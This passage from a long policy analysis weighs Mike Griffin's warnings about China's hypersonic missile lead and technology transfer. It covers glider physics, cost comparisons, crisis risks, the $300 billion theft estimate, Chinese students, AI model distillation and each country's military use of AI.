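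A rule about writing requirements first did not cause these problems. A prototype can show that a missile flies, but not that a factory can make a dozen a year, and Griffin said much less about factories than about prototypes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) adds that faults found in early flights caused a production bottleneck, because the services stopped building missiles until one flew successfully. Soldiers were so little involved in the key flight test that their views did not shape the later design changes. Griffin had recommended the opposite.

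Some of the evidence does support Griffin's call for steady funding. Officials told GAO that funding cuts had left them without the spare test missiles they had planned on, so each fault caused a longer delay. GAO also found that the two services still lack a common investment strategy. In 2019 the Pentagon told Griffin's office to set up a council to coordinate spending on the shared glider. That council is no longer active, and it would have had trouble anyway if it could only advise.

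The other programmes have not caught up either. The Air Force may start buying a hypersonic cruise missile in fiscal year 2027, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the Air Force needs results from at least three flight tests before deciding. It has also given Lockheed Martin a $694 million contract to produce an air-launched hypersonic missile, according to Fulco in *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates*.

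### Whether gliders do what ballistic missiles cannot

Being behind in fielding a weapon matters only if the weapon gives its owner a new capability. Cameron Tracy and David Wright tested whether hypersonic gliders offer one in *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Science & Global Security, 2020). They modelled the flight of a glider similar to HTV-2, an experimental vehicle that DARPA flew in 2010 and 2011. They used the lift, drag and gravity acting on it to calculate its speed, its path and how brightly its hot surface would glow in the infrared. They then compared the glider with a ballistic missile on a low, flat path.

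Over intercontinental distances the glider was slower, because air that provides lift also causes drag. In a steady glide at speed *v*, the vehicle slows at a rate of

(*g* − *v*²/*r*) ÷ (*L*/*D*)

where *g* is gravity, *r* is the distance from the Earth's centre and *L*/*D* is the ratio of lift to drag. At 3 kilometres a second and a ratio of 2.5, which is typical for such a craft, it loses about 200 metres a second of speed every minute, and more when it turns. A ballistic warhead spends most of its flight in space, where there is almost no drag. The air also makes the glider hot, and Tracy and Wright found that existing American satellites could see it for most of its flight. They called the weapon an evolutionary development rather than a revolutionary one.

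Defenders of hypersonic weapons can fairly reply that Griffin was worried about the western Pacific, and that a result for intercontinental flight may not hold for a glider flying 1,500 kilometres. They can also reply that a satellite that can see a glider may still not locate it precisely enough to guide an interceptor. Griffin made this distinction in November 2018, when he said "We can see it and find it" but added that sensors needed to be closer. He therefore disagrees with Tracy and Wright about detection less than it first appears. The critics have the better case on speed, since the Congressional Research Service also finds that hypersonic weapons are no faster than ballistic warheads.

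In *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office compared hypersonic gliders with ballistic missiles of similar range whose warheads can manoeuvre in the last part of their flight. It estimated that buying 300 of the ballistic missiles and keeping them for 20 years would cost about $13.4 billion, while 300 gliders would cost $17.9 billion, a third more. It judged that the gliders would be more likely to get through only if the enemy had highly effective long-range defences that intercept warheads in space.

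Supporters can answer that China is testing interceptors that work in space, so a weapon meant to last 20 years should be ready for them. That is reasonable, but gliders are still more useful to China, because American ships in the Pacific already carry such interceptors and a glider can fly under them. An American glider would have fewer of these defences to avoid. Griffin wanted to respond with the same kind of weapon, which treats the two countries' needs as the same, when the larger American problem was probably defence.

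Defending particular places may also be easier than Griffin's warnings suggested. Sayler quotes the physicist James Acton, who thinks engineers could plausibly adapt THAAD, an American system that protects small areas, to stop hypersonic missiles. Acton objects that covering the whole continental United States would take an unaffordable number of batteries, but Kadena and Guam are small areas. A large enough raid could still overwhelm their defences, as Griffin said, but so could a large raid of ballistic missiles.

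Griffin's claim that a president would have to yield or "go nuclear" is the weakest part of his case. The United States could use submarines, bombers and cruise missiles to retaliate for an attack on a carrier, without using hypersonic or nuclear weapons. A conventional reply would be harder and less certain to succeed if Chinese air defences stopped many of the slower weapons, as Griffin could argue they would, but a president would still have that option. China's ballistic missiles had posed much the same problem for years, and the hypersonic gliders made it somewhat worse.

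### Mistakes in a crisis, and proposals for limits

If both sides have fast missiles aimed at valuable targets, each may feel it has to fire first before it loses its own. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could start a war neither side had planned. Griffin believed that the American lag invited aggression and that American missiles would deter it. But an eight-missile battery is a tempting target as well as a threat, so its crew would have reason to fire early.

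Another danger is that a government might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, because radar cannot show which warhead it carries. *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) quotes a Pentagon assessment that the DF-27, in the 5,000 to 8,000 kilometre range class, may carry a glider as well as conventional and nuclear payloads. *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Chinese gliders that carry air-to-air missiles and raises the same risk. American gliders are all non-nuclear, but China would have to trust that, and US Strategic Command, which also controls American nuclear missiles, helps plan Dark Eagle's strikes.

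The DF-26 ballistic missile can also carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, so gliders did not create this danger. But they add uncertainty about the target. A ballistic warhead's path shows roughly where it will land, whereas a glider heading towards an airfield might turn towards a nuclear missile base.

The physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a ban on hypersonic flight tests in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015. Long-range tests are hard to hide, so a ban would be easier to verify than most limits on software. In 2015 it might have kept both countries from developing a working weapon. Now it would leave China with hundreds of missiles and the United States with a handful, so the United States would have little reason to sign. Sayler lists milder steps, including exchanging information and expanding New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. That treaty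 expired in February 2026, and China never belonged to it.

Export limits have better prospects. In *Hypersonic Missile Proliferation* (2017), Richard Speier and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed that the United States, Russia and China agree not to sell complete hypersonic missiles or their main parts to other countries. All three could keep what they have and would have fewer owners of such weapons to worry about, though the agreement would not reduce the rivalry between them.

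### The American decision not to build them

Griffin attributed America's lag to its own decisions, an explanation that does not depend on Chinese espionage. He told Heinrichs that the United States had done almost all of the underlying research on hypersonic flight. "We chose not to weaponize it," he said. He explained that Washington saw no threat that called for such a weapon and did not think the world needed another class of weapons. He called the lack of progress over more than a decade "a deliberate choice".

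The United States held back for years and China built the missile anyway, which is good evidence for Griffin's warning about restraint. Anyone who argues that China would slow down if the United States did has to explain why China didn't slow down in this case.

Still, the United States had shown less restraint than Griffin suggested. It had been pursuing fast non-nuclear strike weapons since the early 2000s, with modest budgets, and GAO traces Strategic Command's requirement for one to the same period. Some of the delay came from concern that Russia might mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear attack, which was one reason Congress refused in 2007 and 2008 to pay for conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles.

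Washington was also building missile defences throughout this time. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that Russia had developed gliders in response. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar argument about China, that it wanted missiles that could survive an American first strike and get past missile defences. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, and China's medium-range gliders are also useful for attacking American bases, whatever defences those bases have. But if the argument is even partly right, China was reacting to American missile defences, and its gliders are a poor test of how it would respond to broader American restraint. In that case, the satellites and interceptors that Griffin wanted would give Beijing a reason to build more.

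The history also makes theft an unlikely main cause of the gap. China could not have copied a finished American hypersonic weapon, because none existed. It could have used American chips and published or stolen American research, but it still had to design, test and manufacture the DF-17. Meanwhile, the United States had better access to the same research but did not make the effort.

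## How much China's progress owed to American technology, including in AI

Griffin blamed theft for much of China's progress, though not for the hypersonic gap. On 21 June 2018, he and three other officials told the House Armed Services Committee that China was taking American technology on a scale that endangered America's military lead. This claim is harder to check than a count of missiles, because outsiders can rarely see a stolen design inside a finished weapon and China acquired much of the technology legally.

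### The June 2018 hearing

Technology transfer is any movement of know-how from one country to another. It happens when a hacker copies the plans of an aircraft, a Chinese company buys an American start-up, or a student earns a doctorate in California and goes home. Griffin began with theft. In the House Armed Services Committee's printed record, *Military Technology Transfer* (2019), he compared it to China's building of islands in disputed waters, since both broke rules that other countries follow. He called it "adversarial behavior" and said the United States should treat China accordingly.

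The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials from several departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can recommend that the president block them. Griffin complained that it reviewed each deal separately, when he was more worried about the overall pattern of purchases. He added that even a company with no sensitive technology could give a foreign owner a way into American networks through its software updates.

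Congress largely agreed. An August 2018 law extended CFIUS reviews to some minority stakes and to property near military bases, and said the committee could consider patterns of recent deals in a critical technology. Chinese direct investment in the United States had already begun to fall, partly because Beijing was restricting how much money companies could take abroad. The research firm Rhodium Group counted about $46 billion of this investment in 2016 and about $5 billion in 2018.

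Griffin's history was less reliable. He said that during the Cold War nobody would have put "commercial deal" and "Soviet Union" in one sentence. But in 1972 alone, American companies sold the Soviet Union huge amounts of grain, Pepsi agreed to sell cola there, and the Nixon administration let a Vermont firm export machines for grinding the tiny ball bearings used in missile guidance. He also said that some 20 years of Chinese investment was the reason American companies no longer always made the best microchips. But the manufacturers that had caught up with them were in Taiwan and South Korea.

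Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the main reason for America's shrinking lead was that "the rest of the world is catching up". The Second World War had wrecked every other industrial power, which left the United States dominant for decades, and he thought that dominance was never going to last. He gave the example of Airbus. Washington had tolerated European subsidies for it when American firms held about 85 percent of the aircraft market, and Airbus grew into a serious rival to Boeing. Smith accepted that China stole some technology, and he wanted tighter controls, but he expected hard competition even if the theft stopped.

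Rick Larsen, another Democrat, objected to the witnesses' proposed remedy, a "whole of government" response, and said they threw the term around "like it is candy at a parade". He pointed out that the Commerce Department was holding regular meetings to help American companies win work in China's Belt and Road building programme, which a witness had just called a problem. When another member asked whether leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact without China, had hurt national security, Griffin said he lacked the expertise to comment. He had also never discussed Chinese ties to universities with the leaders of the Education Department. But Griffin had himself told the committee that this was "a whole of government strategy that we do not have", so he and Larsen disagreed less than they appeared to.

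### The 300 billion dollar estimate

Most of the figures at the hearing came from people other than Griffin. Mac Thornberry, the chairman, read out findings from *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a study for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. The study listed the ways China obtained American technology and put the cost of stolen intellectual property at $300 billion a year. The Department of Defense (2018) repeated the number in a joint written statement that carried Griffin's name.

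Brown and Singh had taken the figure from the IP Commission (2013), a private group of former officials and executives. The commission was estimating theft by every country, and it put China's share at between 50 and 80 percent, which would be $150 billion to $240 billion.

The commission did not measure the total either, and called the exact figure "unknowable". Conversable Economist's *U.S. Intellectual Property and China* (2013) quotes its reasoning. The commission listed several kinds of loss, then said the total was at least in the range of American exports to Asia, which were $320 billion in 2012. The export figure is unrelated to theft and only gave readers a sense of size.

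An earlier official estimate was much lower. China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019) cites the US International Trade Commission, which in 2010 put American losses to China at $48.2 billion in sales, royalties and licence fees. The estimate ranged from $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion because many firms could not calculate their losses. The IP Commission argued that poor data made such estimates too low, which may be true but doesn't support any particular higher figure.

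In an update, the IP Commission raised the figure to between $225 billion and $600 billion for counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets, again from all countries. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing later cited that range as the cost of Chinese theft alone.

Even a correct total of the losses from piracy and theft would be a poor measure of how much they helped China's weapons. Pirated office software adds to the total but does nothing for a missile. A stolen guidance design might add little, because its owner would lose few sales, yet matter enormously in a war.

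### American technology in Chinese weapons

Individual cases are better evidence, and some are serious. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft, including the C-17 transport.

In hypersonics the documented help came mostly through trade. The Washington Post reported in April 2021 that a Chinese military research centre was using a supercomputer to simulate the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. A Chinese company, Phytium, had designed the computer's chips with American software, and a factory in Taiwan had made them. The research centre had been on an American export blacklist since 1999, and Washington added Phytium within days of the report. In October 2022 the newspaper reported that Chinese middlemen had handled some 300 sales of American technology since 2019, much of it engineering software,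 to Chinese groups working on hypersonic weapons or other missiles. One scientist at a laboratory that tests hypersonic vehicles said the laboratory could not do certain things without foreign technology.

Griffin was right that American technology was reaching Chinese weapons laboratories. But sales that began in 2019 came too late to explain the DF-17, which China paraded that October, and China was already flying gliders by 2014. Simulation software also requires a great deal of work from its users. American engineers had the same programs but no weapon in service, because Washington had decided not to build one. When a congressman suggested at the June hearing that rivals had taken American ideas in hypersonics, Griffin talked instead about American groundwork that the Pentagon had "let lie".

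China also funded much research of its own. Anthony Schinella, the intelligence officer at the hearing, said that Chinese investment in American technology totaled about $40 billion from 2007 to 2017, including $5.3 billion in 2017. He put China's own spending on research and development that year at $279 billion, up more than 70 percent since 2010. The 2017 investment was therefore about 2 percent of the research budget. That ratio understates what China gained, since a well-chosen purchase can save far more than it costs, but the understatement would have to be huge for purchases to be the main source of China's progress.

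The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found in 2023 that China produced nearly half of the world's most-cited papers on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics. American weapons laboratories keep much of their best work secret, so citations probably exaggerate China's lead. The institute also found that across 44 technologies, about a fifth of China's most-cited papers had authors with postgraduate training in the United States or four close allies.

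Brown and Singh, whose study did much to alarm Congress, also gave examples of Chinese invention. One was the Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016. It ran on Chinese-designed processors, whereas an earlier Chinese machine had used Intel's. In 2015 the US government had stopped Intel from supplying several Chinese supercomputing centres. China had begun work on its own processors long before the ban, but the ban gave it another reason to finish them.

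### Students

Griffin asked the committee whether the country wanted to admit 30,000 Chinese doctoral students in science and engineering to its universities, "as we have today", and whether the benefits were worth it. He said the United States had decided as a nation not to do such things when it was competing with the Soviet Union, but had made no such decision about China. He said it was not for him to say what the answer should be, but he came close to giving one later in the hearing, when he called the students a well-documented "avenue of access" that the country would not want China to have.

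He had sounded quite different two months earlier. In a written reply that the Senate Armed Services Committee printed with the April hearing, he praised foreign graduate students, who "teach our undergraduates, and make impressive research discoveries", and urged the Pentagon to hire the best minds from around the world, though he also asked for a reasonable balance to avoid unintended transfers of knowledge. The April question was about foreign students in general, and officials' staff often draft such replies, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other. But his June question can't be answered sensibly without knowing how many Chinese students stay, and he gave only the number who arrive.

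Most of them stay in the United States. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 were still living there in 2017. At that rate, about 27,000 of Griffin's 30,000 would stay and 3,000 would leave. Those who leave could still matter a good deal. Schinella said that China recruited Western-trained experts for key programmes and used returnees to improve its university courses. Later graduates may leave more often, now that China offers better jobs and the United States is less welcoming.

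The IP Commission, the source of the theft estimate, recommended many more green cards for foreign science graduates with job offers, arguing that America was training talented people and then sending them home to compete with it.

A famous precedent from Griffin's own field is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born engineer who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He was among the first to use the word "hypersonic", in 1946, and later proposed a rocket plane that would glide to its destination. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a Communist and took away his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. His case shows how much knowledge one returning scientist can take with him, and that suspicion can drive such a person out.

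Visa limits had begun before Griffin spoke. Ambrose (2018), in *DOD R&D Chief Mike Griffin Suggests US Consider Cold War Stance*, reported that consular officers could already shorten visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields, and that university associations feared the limits would damage American research. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September, and CSET estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year. These figures don't show whether the policy slowed the development of any Chinese weapon.

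The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was meant to catch spies and thieves. Its successes included the 2021 conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, for plotting to steal jet-engine technology from General Electric. Many other cases involved academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions, and several of those collapsed. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after a year. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in December 2021 and found that about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though many were still awaiting trial. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the economic espionage law, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

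The policy harmed people whom nobody had accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower. Even so, because nine in ten Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the United States, a policy that persuades a few more in every hundred to leave could easily transfer more knowledge to China than it protects.

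The US government has still not made the decision Griffin asked for. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but in August President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

### Chinese AI models and distillation

By then much of what Griffin had wanted was in place. CFIUS was stricter, Chinese investment had shrunk, and since October 2022 Washington had also restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips. If China had depended mainly on American investments and laboratories, it should have fallen further behind in AI.

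China has narrowed the American lead in AI since 2018. In December of that year Griffin's deputy, Lisa Porter, told Congress that the United States was ahead in AI but in danger of losing its lead. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019) records that she credited the lead to decades of government funding for American universities and a private sector that turned research into products quickly. By December 2026 the lead was down to months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly released American models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is wider.

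American officials attribute much of this to distillation, a newer form of transfer. A developer sends a stronger "teacher" model thousands of questions, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

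AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI models to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They published the method in November 2024 and warned that relying too much on distillation, which means training one model on another's output, could stifle original work. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

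An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denied in July that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation.

The public evidence fits the second view better. The published examples mostly involve researchers using American models that are now old to improve smaller or specialised ones, which is far from building a model that nearly matches the best. Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything the teacher model does, and the student model still needs a lot of computing power. But a company copying a rival's newest model on a large scale would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows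 if American companies manage to block distillation.

China's reliance on American hardware is easier to establish. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type adapted for China to comply with American export rules. In November 2026 Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would make little sense if Chinese developers could easily do without those chips. But they bought many of them openly from a willing American seller, which is not the theft Griffin described.

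### Which military uses AI faster

Griffin cared most about fielding technology, and a narrow gap between models doesn't show which armed forces are using them. Chinese military researchers are trying to. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), also a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 80 papers and patents. One came from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, whose researchers could not run secret software code through a foreign model on their own networks. So they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military systems. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences put a target-recognition model on tactical hardware for simulated operations at sea.

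These papers describe experiments, and GPT-3.5 was years out of date when the Beijing unit published its work in 2025. Chinese industry can move faster. In February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough, the state arms company Norinco showed a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. That is close to the driverless supply truck Griffin had hoped for, though showing the vehicle does not establish that the Chinese military has fielded it.

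The United States has shown more military AI in actual use than China has. Its Maven system uses AI to pick out objects in images from drones and satellites, and in February 2024 American forces used such software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users. That December the Pentagon opened a chatbot service to about three million troops, civilian staff and contractors. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese experts and found them worried about their own side's poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust.

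Judging by public information, the United States is probably ahead in getting AI to its forces, though Chinese developers are catching up on the models themselves. This evidence is limited, because user numbers don't prove that the software helps anyone fight better, and the Pentagon advertises its projects while the Chinese military hides many of its own.
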